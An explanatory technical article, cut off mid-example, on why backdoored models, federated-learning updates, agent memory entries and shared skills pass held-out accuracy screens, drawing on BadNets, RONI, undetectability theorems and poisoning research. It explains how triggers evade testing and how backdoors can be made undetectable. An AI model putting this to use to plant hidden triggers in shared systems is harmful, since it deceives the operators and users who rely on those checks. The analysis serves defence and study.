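# Backdoors That Pass Accuracy Tests in Federated Learning and Agent Memory

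## What a backdoor is and how an accuracy screen works

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model, or in a software agent built on one, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A trigger can be a phrase, an image feature or a situation. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. The stripe is the trigger, and someone deliberately built the link between it and the wrong label into the model. The classifier labels ordinary photographs about as well as similar classifiers do, so a person who tests it only on those will find nothing wrong.

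This matters most for systems that many parties build together. Some AI systems now take in model updates, records of past tasks or written instructions from people their operators have never met. An obvious way to screen out bad contributions is to add each one and check whether the system performs worse. Backdoors can pass this test, and the reasons start with how researchers measure them.

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour occurs. In the notation of *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), slightly simplified, they are

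$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\left[F'(x) = y\right]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{trig}}}\left[F'(\tau(x)) = y^{\text{atk}}(x)\right]$$

where $F'$ is the backdoored model, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct answer, $\tau(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, and $y^{\text{atk}}(x)$ the output the attacker wants. Suppose the striped-car classifier gets 908 of 1,000 ordinary photographs right and calls 97 of 100 striped cars birds. Its clean accuracy is 90.8% and its attack success rate is 97%. The two figures come from different photographs, so a tester who has only the first set learns nothing about the second figure.

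In the formula, someone adds the trigger to an input. Nobody has to add a racing stripe, because some cars already have one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor, in contrast to backdoors that respond to a special pattern of pixels, which the attacker has to paste into each image. The success of a semantic backdoor can be hard to measure. The image collection they used had only 21 photographs of cars with racing stripes. For each trigger, they held back three photographs and tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so the measured success rate depends on very few distinct cars.

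Attack success rate and clean accuracy are both harder to interpret for agents, because a backdoor can take effect at one step and fail at the next. An agent may retrieve a planted record without changing what it does, and a changed action may still do no harm. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it counts retrievals, actions or final effects. The meaning of clean accuracy also varies. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks on agents, uses a separate verifier for each kind of task: exact match for question answering, unit tests for code, completion for web tasks, and safety constraints for driving. But its "clean" score comes from a benign agent with no trigger present, so it is a baseline for comparison and doesn't measure how well a compromised agent does ordinary work.

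### Backdoors and their neighbours

Backdoors are a form of poisoning, in which an attacker interferes with how a model is trained. The earliest poisoning attacks aimed to make a model worse at everything. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning, because it aims to make the model unusable, and notes that defenders can usually detect it by watching standard performance metrics, which drop sharply. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the model's answer on a few chosen samples. A backdoor differs from both because it has a trigger, and any input containing the trigger gets the wrong answer, including inputs that did not exist at the time of the attack.

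People also confuse backdoors with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that adversarial examples exploit the existing boundaries a model draws between classes, while a backdoor moves those boundaries. In their example, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to do this with adversarial examples, but a backdoor would make every car that runs the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

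That a backdoored model can satisfy its owner's tests is as old an observation as the study of backdoors in neural networks. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described what NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They imagined a user who pays an outside company to train a network, does not fully trust the company, and so keeps back a validation set that the company never sees. The user accepts the network $F$ only if its accuracy on that set reaches a target:

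$$A(F, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

Gu and colleagues found that a dishonest company could meet the accuracy target and also plant a backdoor. Their honest network read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They then trained 90 backdoored versions, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. On ordinary digits, the worst of the 90 had an error rate 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and some made fewer errors than the honest network. On triggered digits, the backdoor failed at most 0.09% of the time.

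The results for street signs were less clear-cut. The honest detector averaged 90.0% accuracy across three classes of US sign. Three backdoored detectors, each with a different small sticker as its trigger, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and each classified more than 90% of stop signs with its sticker as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues call these averages comparable to the honest detector's and say that the backdoored networks would pass validation. But a user who checked each class separately would probably have noticed a problem with the 87.1% detector, because its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. The 90.2% detector is harder to catch, because its average accuracy was higher than the honest detector's.

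Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US detector on Swedish signs. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, against 72.7% for one retrained from a clean US detector, so a user choosing between them on validation accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the clean one.

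They explain that the validation set holds only clean images, so validation alone cannot be enough. They contrast their attack with earlier work by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training, where poisoning a tenth of the data caused a chosen class to be misclassified 99% of the time. A validation set would have exposed that earlier attack, and the model would probably never have reached users.

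### Three systems that take contributions

Outsourced training has one supplier and one customer. Shared systems have many suppliers, and the customer may not know who they are.

The first such system to attract backdoor research was federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on private data and a server averages their changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for data that people would rather keep on their phones, such as photographs and typed messages. Training goes in rounds. The server picks a random group of participants and sends each of them the current shared model, known as the global model. Each participant trains its copy further on its own data and sends back the result. The server combines what it receives into a new global model, giving more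 weight to participants who hold more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of model parameters that participant $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples held by all participants in the average. A phone with 200 of 10,000 examples has a weight of 2%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the same step in terms of changes to the global model, without weighting by data:

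$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

$G^t$ is the global model, $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s locally trained copy, $m$ is the number of participants in the round, $N$ is the number in the whole system, and $\eta$ is a rate that controls how far the global model moves. If $\eta = N/m$, the new global model is the plain average of the local ones. Each bracket is one participant's update, which an operator might want to vet.

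McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks, each on its own small sample, and averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random settings, but it did better on the full training data than either network alone when they had started from the same settings. Federated learning meets the second condition because everyone in a round starts from the same global model. The private data never reach the server, so it can check only the returned parameters. Honest updates also differ a good deal from one another, because one person's photographs or messages look little like another's.

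Agents offer a second way in, through memory. A language model that acts through tools can improve with no change to its parameters if it keeps a record of what it has tried. *Memento* (2025) sets out the loop formally. The agent holds a case bank $M_t$, in which every case is a triple: the situation, the action taken, and the reward that followed. Faced with a new situation $s_t$, the agent retrieves a case $c_t$ according to a retrieval policy $\mu(c \mid s_t, M_t)$. The language model adapts that case into an action $a_t$, and the new triple goes into the bank:

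$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(s_t, a_t, r_t)\}$$

A case bank is one kind of retrieval store, a collection of past cases or documents that an agent searches for material relevant to its current task. Many stores search using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The agent turns its current task into an embedding and fetches the entries with the nearest embeddings. An entry far from the current task isn't retrieved, so it doesn't affect what the agent does.

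A bad record hurts only its owner until agents share their records. The framework in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lets agents directly inherit the rules, skills and cases another agent has acquired, and treats them as an asset of the whole group. *MemCo* (2026) restricts sharing more. It keeps concrete cases in local memory and lets only abstracted records move to global memory, after they meet eligibility rules and a statistical threshold for supporting evidence.

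Shared skills are the third route. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates skills from cases by how much they have been processed. A case records an event nearly as it happened and contains no function interfaces or logic for coordinating steps. Skills spread through repositories, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists unsafe distribution among the problems a repository must avoid. In *SkillClaw* (2026), a validator runs each night, and the skills it accepts go out to every user the next day.

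### The accuracy screen

An operator of any of these systems faces the same decision about a contribution from a stranger. An accuracy screen settles it by experiment. The operator first builds the system without the contribution and scores it on a held-out set, meaning test cases kept apart from training. Then the operator builds the system again with the contribution included and scores it on the same cases. If accuracy has fallen by more than a set tolerance, the contribution stays out. In symbols, for a system $S$, a contribution $c$, a held-out set $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the operator admits $c$ when

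$$A(S, D) - A(S + c, D) \leq \varepsilon$$

In federated learning, building the system means averaging the round's updates with and without the one in question. For a memory entry or a skill, it means running the agent through the same tasks twice, once with the addition and once without. *BadNets* uses a slightly different rule, in which the user compares a single finished model with a fixed target. Comparing two versions of one system lets the operator attribute a change in the score to one contributor.

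In an invented example, the operator tests the image classifier on 1,000 held-out photographs and rejects any update that lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point. The classifier starts at 91% accuracy. One participant sends an update trained on scrambled labels, which lowers accuracy to 84%, so the operator rejects it. A second participant sends an update carrying the racing-stripe backdoor, which lowers accuracy only to 90.8%, so the operator admits it. The classifier then labels 97 of every 100 striped cars as birds. The held-out score would still be 90.8% if it labeled none of them as birds, because none of the held-out photographs shows a striped car.

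A stricter operator might cut the tolerance to 0.1 points and catch this particular update, but would also reject many honest ones, since any new contribution changes the score slightly. A stricter tolerance also wouldn't stop every backdoor. In one of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues built a network that labeled every digit carrying the trigger as the next digit up. It misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for the honest network, so it would pass even with a tolerance of zero.

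### From spam filters to federated learning

The accuracy screen comes from spam filtering. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley studied a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. They showed that an attacker could make it hide legitimate mail by sending messages stuffed with ordinary words, which the filter then learned to treat as signs of spam. Their remedy, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter trains on it. They drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail, trained the filter with and without the suspect message, counted the change in mistakes, and averaged over five draws. Each of these "dictionary attack" messages reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two values caught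 all the attack messages and flagged no others.

The experiment was small, and a larger one found a narrower gap. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) replaced the hand-picked cut-off with one derived from data. They ran the same before-and-after comparison on a calibration set of messages already in the inbox, and rejected a new message if the change it caused was more than three standard deviations below the median for that set. The screen again stopped every dictionary attack. It also rejected about 3% of harmless messages and made training take roughly a hundred times as long, since testing each candidate message meant training several filters. After screening, the filter caught 87% of spam, up from 80%, apparently because some legitimate mail had been doing more harm than good. Its accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 97% to 95%.

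RONI did much worse against what Barreno and colleagues call a focused attack, which aims to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, the screen removed only a quarter of the attack messages. When the attacker could guess a tenth of the words, it removed 7%. They explain that a dictionary attack disturbs the handling of all sorts of mail, so the damage appears in whatever messages the tester uses, whereas the one email under attack may resemble nothing in the test set. A focused attack has a single victim message and no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but it escapes the screen in the same way the striped-car update did. The Berkeley group reported the problem in its first paper, nine years before *BadNets*.

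RONI as first written needs the training data in one place, and federated learning exists to avoid that. Fung, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing in the Dark*, got round this by testing model updates in place of training examples. Their system, TorMentor, lets anonymous participants train a model together. From time to time it sends everyone the same snapshot of the model, applies each returned update to the snapshot separately, and measures the change in error on a validation set. The scores add up over rounds. A participant whose total crosses a threshold has to solve harder computational puzzles before contributing again, so bad behaviour becomes expensive without leading to outright expulsion. (Readers who look the method up will meet it under several names. Fung and colleagues expand RONI as "Reject on Negative Influence", and NIST as "Region of Non-Interest", which seems to be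 a slip.)

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea the form closest to an accuracy screen for federated learning. For each participant's model, the server computes two global models, A with that participant included and B without it, and scores both on a small validation set. In error-rate-based rejection, the participant's impact is the difference between the two error rates, $E_A - E_B$. In loss-based rejection, it is the difference in loss, $L_A - L_B$, where loss measures how much probability the model gave to the correct answers. Loss is more sensitive to small changes. With 100 validation examples, as in the paper, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, while the loss changes even when small shifts in those probabilities leave the error rate the same.

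Unlike the rule in the worked example, their rule for acting on the scores has no tolerance. The server assumes that at most $c$ participants are malicious and removes the $c$ with the largest impact every round, even if all the participants are honest. A backdoored update that barely moves the score would still tend to rank among the harmless ones, so using a ranking instead of a tolerance offers little extra protection against it.

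Fang and colleagues tested both versions with 100 participants, 20 of whom were malicious and trying to raise the global model's error rate. The results depended heavily on how the server combined the remaining updates. One method, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. An attack tailored to it raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Loss-based rejection brought the rate back to 12%, but error-rate-based rejection reduced it only to 21%. Another method, Krum, keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. An attack on Krum raised the error rate from 14% to 72%, and loss-based rejection reduced it only to 58%. With a third method, which takes the median of each parameter, error-rate-based rejection made one attack worse, raising the error rate from 19% to 25%, probably because it rejected honest updates. Later studies of accuracy screening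 in federated learning tested backdoors directly.

So these screens have a mixed record even against damage to overall performance, the problem they were meant for. Nelson's group wanted to stop junk mail from ruining a filter. Fang and colleagues wanted to stop a few participants from making a shared model useless, and they state that their work covers only untargeted attacks. They mention a variant of RONI, by Suciu and colleagues, that measures a training example's effect on only one target classification. To use it, a defender must already know which classification is under attack.

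## What a held-out test can and cannot reveal

A backdoor can lower a held-out score in two ways: through test cases that carry its trigger, and through any damage it does to ordinary ones. Suppose a share $p$ of the held-out cases carry the trigger. Let $a_0$ be the system's accuracy on the cases without the trigger and $a_1$ its accuracy on the cases with it. Let $a_0'$ and $a_1'$ be the same two figures once the operator has added the contribution. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it falls by

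$$(1-p)(a_0-a_0') + p\,(a_1-a_1')$$

A backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary inputs can lower test accuracy by at most $p$, the share of test cases that contain the trigger, because accuracy on those cases can fall no further than from 100% to 0%. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a striped car, the racing-stripe backdoor can lower the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. An operator who tolerates a one-point drop would admit the backdoor even if ten photographs in 1,000 showed striped cars.

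A held-out test measures the first term well. Scrambled training labels make that term large, so the screen catches them. But an attacker has a strong incentive to keep it near zero, and large models usually have enough spare capacity to make this possible.

The operator can also raise $p$ on purpose. Adding 100 striped cars to the 1,000 photographs would raise $p$ to about 9%, and the backdoor would easily fail the screen. But the operator would first have to suspect that racing stripes are the trigger.

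### How many random tests it takes

An operator who suspects nothing in particular has to rely on chance. Now let $p$ be the share of triggered inputs in the data from which the operator draws test cases. Each independent draw misses them with probability $1-p$, so $n$ draws include at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, a held-out set of 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance of including one. A set of 100, the size Fang and colleagues used, has a chance of about 1%. For a 95% chance, the operator needs about 30,000 tests, because the probability of missing the trigger, $(1-p)^n$ for trigger rate $p$ and $n$ tests, must fall to 0.05. That many tests is practical for an image classifier, but an agent that spends ten minutes on each task would need about 5,000 hours of running time for every contribution.

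Including a triggered case is also not the same as noticing it. A score from a random sample has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $a$ is the true accuracy. At 90% accuracy and 1,000 cases, this comes to about 0.95 percentage points. One extra failure moves the score by 0.1 points, so it disappears in the noise. Larger samples reduce the noise slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, while the backdoor's effect on the score stays at $p$ or less. With $p$ at one in 10,000, the two become equal only at nine million tests.

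| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 1,000 tests include one | Tests for a 95% chance of including one | Tests before the largest effect on the score equals one standard error, at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 | 9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3 million | 90 billion |

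The last column is too pessimistic in one respect. Because the screen scores both versions of the system on the same cases, the luck of drawing easy or hard cases largely cancels out. If the contribution changed only the answers to triggered inputs, a single changed answer would stand out. But honest contributions change many answers. Suppose an update changes whether the classifier is right on 20 of 1,000 cases, each as likely to be a gain as a loss. Chance alone typically produces a net change of four or five cases, or about 0.45 percentage points. This is half the earlier figure but still several times larger than the effect of one extra failure.

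The screen records only the number of failures, so a person who read them one by one would do better. At 90% accuracy, 30,000 tests produce about 3,000 ordinary failures and, on average, three triggered ones. That person might notice that three of the cars labelled as birds had racing stripes.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Running the same 1,000 cases every night for a month does not amount to 30,000 independent tests, because a trigger missing from the set on the first night is missing every night. Near-duplicates, such as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' altered copies of three photographs, cause a milder form of the same problem.

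### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for a test that turns up no failures of some particular kind. If $n$ independent tests contain none, the true rate of such failures is, with 95% confidence, below about $3/n$. This is the rule of three, and it comes from the same equation. A failure rate $r$ produces no failures in $n$ tests with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting that to 0.05 gives

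$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. An operator who tests 1,000 random photographs and finds no car labelled as a bird can therefore put the rate of that mistake below 0.3%.

A held-out test with no failures offers real reassurance about accidents but much less about an attacker, because it limits only how often the failure occurs among inputs like those in the test. For a backdoor, that rate is how often the trigger appears multiplied by how often the backdoor works when it does (the attack success rate). After 30,000 tests without a failure, the product is below one in 10,000, but the attack success rate could still be 100% if the trigger is rare enough. An attacker who can supply the trigger decides how often it appears once the system is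 in use.

If the trigger is a secret that ordinary data never contain, $p$ is zero, so the chance of finding it in $n$ random inputs, $1-(1-p)^n$, is also zero however large $n$ is. The rule of three still gives a correct limit on the failure rate among ordinary inputs, but the attacker will use inputs that contain the trigger. Random testing hardly does better if the trigger could turn up by chance. A particular string of ten random letters comes up about once in 141 trillion tries, so a tester would need some 420 trillion tries for a 95% chance of hitting it.

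A trigger that never occurs in ordinary data can't affect a held-out score, but it may look odd to a monitor that checks inputs as they arrive. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors that respond to rare but genuine inputs, and excluded inputs with probability zero from their definition on the grounds that these are easier to detect. A rare but genuine input, such as a striped car, does not look odd in that way, though a large enough random sample will eventually include one.

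### Searching for the trigger

Instead of drawing cases at random, a tester could use a program that chooses each query based on the previous answers and searches for inputs on which the model behaves strangely. Theory places statistical and computational limits on what such a search can achieve. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also treat the two separately in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*.

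Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved that no detection method can work against every attacker without assumptions about the attacker, unless the data can take only very few distinct values. They argue that every workable detector relies on such an assumption, openly or not. For example, an operator who adds striped cars to the test set assumes that the attacker may have targeted them. They say that their theorem does not rule out detection in practice.

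The computational limit is more surprising, because it applies even when the clean and backdoored models certainly differ. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) start from a case like the one in *BadNets*. A bank pays an outside company for a classifier of loan applications, and the classifier passes the bank's held-out test. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, and it could sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the company could hide the backdoor so that no test would reveal it.

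They define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and produces a key. The second takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a nearby input $x'$ to which $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from a classifier $h$ that an honest company would have trained. In the usual notation of cryptography, for every efficient test $T$,

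$$\left|\Pr\left[T^{h}=1\right]-\Pr\left[T^{\tilde h}=1\right]\right| \leq \text{a negligible amount}$$

Here $T^h=1$ means that the test outputs "backdoored" after querying $h$ on inputs of its choice. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that size. A test that meets this condition for a given backdoor flags clean and backdoored classifiers almost equally often, so its output is no use for telling them apart.

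Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every training procedure admits a backdoor that is undetectable in the black-box sense, meaning to a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. They also proved the stronger result that, without the backdoor's key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. If an operator compares the two models on a held-out set that anyone could have collected without knowing the key, the models will therefore give the same answer on every case, except with negligible probability. The backdoored model then gets the same score as the original and passes the accuracy test even if no drop in accuracy is allowed.

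The racing-stripe backdoor is not undetectable in this sense, because anyone who thinks of striped cars can photograph one and submit the picture. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectability requires the share of triggered inputs in ordinary data to shrink towards zero, so the $p$ used above must be negligible.

The black-box backdoor also has a property called non-replicability, which means that someone who has seen many ordinary inputs paired with their triggered versions still can't use them to produce a new triggered input. An operator who found a few suspicious loan applications in the logs therefore could not turn them into a general test set.

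### What the theorem takes for granted

The black-box result depends on one mathematical assumption, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it. *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems, and that government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Breaking one encryption scheme would not invalidate the black-box result, which requires only that some one-way function exists.

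The assumption about the attacker matters more for shared systems. In the bank example, the attacker is the company that supplies the whole model. For the black-box result, the company can plant the backdoor in any finished classifier without the training data, but it must be free to hand over whatever model it likes, and somebody with the key must later be able to alter the inputs. A participant in federated learning normally has much less freedom, because the server fixes the structure of the network and averages each update with others before anyone uses the result. A memory entry or a skill isn't a classifier. The theorem rules out a query-only test that works on every model from an untrusted supplier, but it doesn't show that a stranger who sends in one update can plant a backdoor this well hidden.

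### When the tester can read the weights

Many operators have the model itself, so they can read its weights (the numbers set by training) as well as query it. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient test can recognise it even with a complete description of the network. Their black-box backdoor doesn't have that guarantee, and they didn't try to hide it from someone who inspects the network.

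Researchers have achieved white-box undetectability for two narrow kinds of model, both with a single hidden layer. The first uses Random Fourier Features, a method that sets the first layer randomly and trains only the output layer. The second is a similar network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In both cases, the guarantee holds even if the tester also sees the training data. Both results require stronger assumptions. The first relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis for some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The second relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

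In the white-box results, the attacking company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A client could therefore receive a backdoored model even with proof that the company carried out every training step correctly, unless the proof also covered the source of the randomness. However, the white-box backdoors are replicable, meaning that an observer who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on others.

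Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept. In practice, developers train every layer of a network for many more steps, and it was not known whether the backdoor would survive this. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, later extended white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the developer then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves identically but its code is very hard to understand. Their result assumes one-way functions and a powerful form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

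For ordinary networks, access to the weights still helps detect backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues note that poisoning the training data, the obvious way to plant a backdoor, probably fails their white-box standard for undetectability, because existing defences look for the statistical traces that poisoning leaves in a network.

### Checking a network against a reference

To study detection, Wang and colleagues gave the defender a reference function $g$ that supplies the correct answer for every input, and asked how hard it would be to check whether a ReLU network $f$ always agrees with $g$. They proved that the task is NP-hard, but noted that the result may already have been known. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. If any NP-hard problem had an efficient algorithm that worked in all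 cases, so would every problem in NP. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. A 3-SAT formula has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables, some perhaps negated, and at least one of the three must hold. The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Wang and colleagues turn such a formula, with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, into a network whose $n$ inputs lie between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A small part of the network computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each clause, between 0 and 1, which reaches 1 when the input clearly satisfies the clause. The output is

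$$f(x) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) - m + 1\right)$$

If an assignment satisfies all $m$ clauses, the scores add up to $m$ and the output is 1. Conversely, suppose the output is positive for some input, which may have fractional values. Rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1, with one half rounded up, never lowers the output. The rounded input therefore also has a positive output, which is possible only if every clause score is exactly 1, so it is a satisfying assignment. This means the network's output is nonzero for some input if and only if the formula has a solution. If the reference $g$ is zero everywhere, anyone who could quickly decide whether $f$ and $g$ ever differ could quickly solve 3-SAT.

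Random testing can also easily miss the difference between one of these networks and its reference. If the formula has 30 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, the network differs from its reference only when all 30 inputs fall on the correct side of one half. The probability of this happening with uniformly random inputs is one in $2^{30}$, or about one in a billion.

The proposition should be applied to backdoors with care, because Wang and colleagues proved that exact comparison is hard, and that is a stricter task than deciding whether a particular network carries a particular sort of hidden behaviour. They treat finding a backdoor as the same problem as finding any difference from a perfect reference. Real classifiers make ordinary mistakes, so they differ from such a reference whether or not anyone has tampered with them. No real defender has a function that gives the right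 answer for every input, and a defender who had one could use it instead of the network.

NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. If P and NP differ, every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but these may be networks designed to encode difficult formulas. An attacker who trains a classifier to misread striped cars has not designed a network of that kind. The backdoor might leave obvious traces in the weights, and a method could find it quickly without contradicting the proof.

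### The 2026 result on 3-SAT

In October 2026 an AI model at OpenAI refuted a well-known conjecture about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ in the worst case, for a formula with $n$ variables. In a blog post on the refutation, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm as

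$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, which refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, found by one of the company's models.

Both algorithms still take far longer than any fixed power of $n$, so neither is efficient in the sense that matters here. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Wang and colleagues' proof doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so their proposition stands. Their reduction turns $n$ variables into $n$ inputs, so the hypothesis would have implied a stronger claim, that an exact check needs time exponential in the number of inputs. That claim may still be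 true, but the hypothesis can no longer support it.

The new algorithm also shows that a problem's theoretical difficulty can differ greatly from its practical difficulty. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proven bound simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula larger than that. Engineers already solve many real 3-SAT problems with conflict-driven clause learning, a method that remembers the reason for each dead end. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat this method. For someone looking for a backdoor, how tools perform on actual networks matters more than proven bounds.

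### A correction to the second proposition

A common way to search a network for suspicious behaviour is to follow its gradients, which show which small change to an input would raise the network's output fastest. Wang and colleagues' second proposition is that two networks can differ only in a tiny region of inputs, with no gradient outside that region to lead a search into it.

The proof in the 2020 preprint uses two networks with one ReLU each. On inputs $x$ with $n$ coordinates between 0 and 1, they are

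$$f(x)=\max\left(0,\ \bar{x}-1\right), \qquad g(x)=\max\left(0,\ \bar{x}-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the coordinates. The first is zero for every allowed input. The second is positive when the average exceeds one half, or equivalently when the coordinates sum to more than $n/2$. Wang and colleagues state that the set with a sum of at least $n/2$ has a probability of at most $e^{-n/2}$ if inputs are uniformly random.

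That is wrong. Replacing every coordinate $x_i$ by $1-x_i$ leaves the uniform distribution unchanged and swaps sums above $n/2$ with sums below it, so the probability is exactly one half. A tester who tried ten random inputs would land in the supposedly hidden region at least once with a probability of 99.9%. The slip seems to come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value:

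$$\Pr\left(\bar{x} \geq \tfrac12 + t\right) \leq e^{-2nt^2}$$

Here $t$ is the distance above the expected value, which is already one half. Wang and colleagues' figure comes from setting $t=\tfrac12$, as if the expected value were zero. The correct distance is $t=0$, where the inequality gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative.

Raising the threshold fixes the argument. If $g$ becomes positive only when the average exceeds three quarters, then $t=\tfrac14$ and the probability is at most $e^{-n/8}$. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, $n$ is 784 and the bound is about $3\times10^{-43}$. The two networks still differ when every coordinate is 1, where $f$ gives 0 and $g$ gives one quarter. Outside the small region where $g$ is positive, both networks are constant at zero, so a gradient search that starts there gets a zero gradient and no direction to move in.

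In the NeurIPS version, Wang and colleagues describe the regions as having "vanishingly small measure" where the preprint had "exponentially low". They also removed the sketch with the faulty set from the main text and put the proofs in an appendix. The proposition as stated in this version is true, because the higher threshold provides the example it requires.

This example shows only what someone could construct. Real photographs are nothing like uniformly random pixels, and a trained classifier is seldom perfectly flat, so a gradient search on a real backdoored model may well find a slope to follow. The backdoor is also hidden only from this kind of search. Anyone who read the weights of $g$ would see one unit with a threshold of three quarters and immediately know which inputs activate it.

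## How one model can hold both the ordinary task and the backdoor

Hiding from a held-out test would do an attacker little good if planting the backdoor also made the model worse at ordinary inputs. Often it doesn't, and a very small model is enough to show why. Suppose a classifier tells birds from cars using three features of a photograph, each between 0 and 1: how strongly it shows wings ($x_1$), wheels ($x_2$) and a racing stripe ($x_3$). It computes a score

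$$s = 4x_1 - 4x_2 + w\,x_3$$

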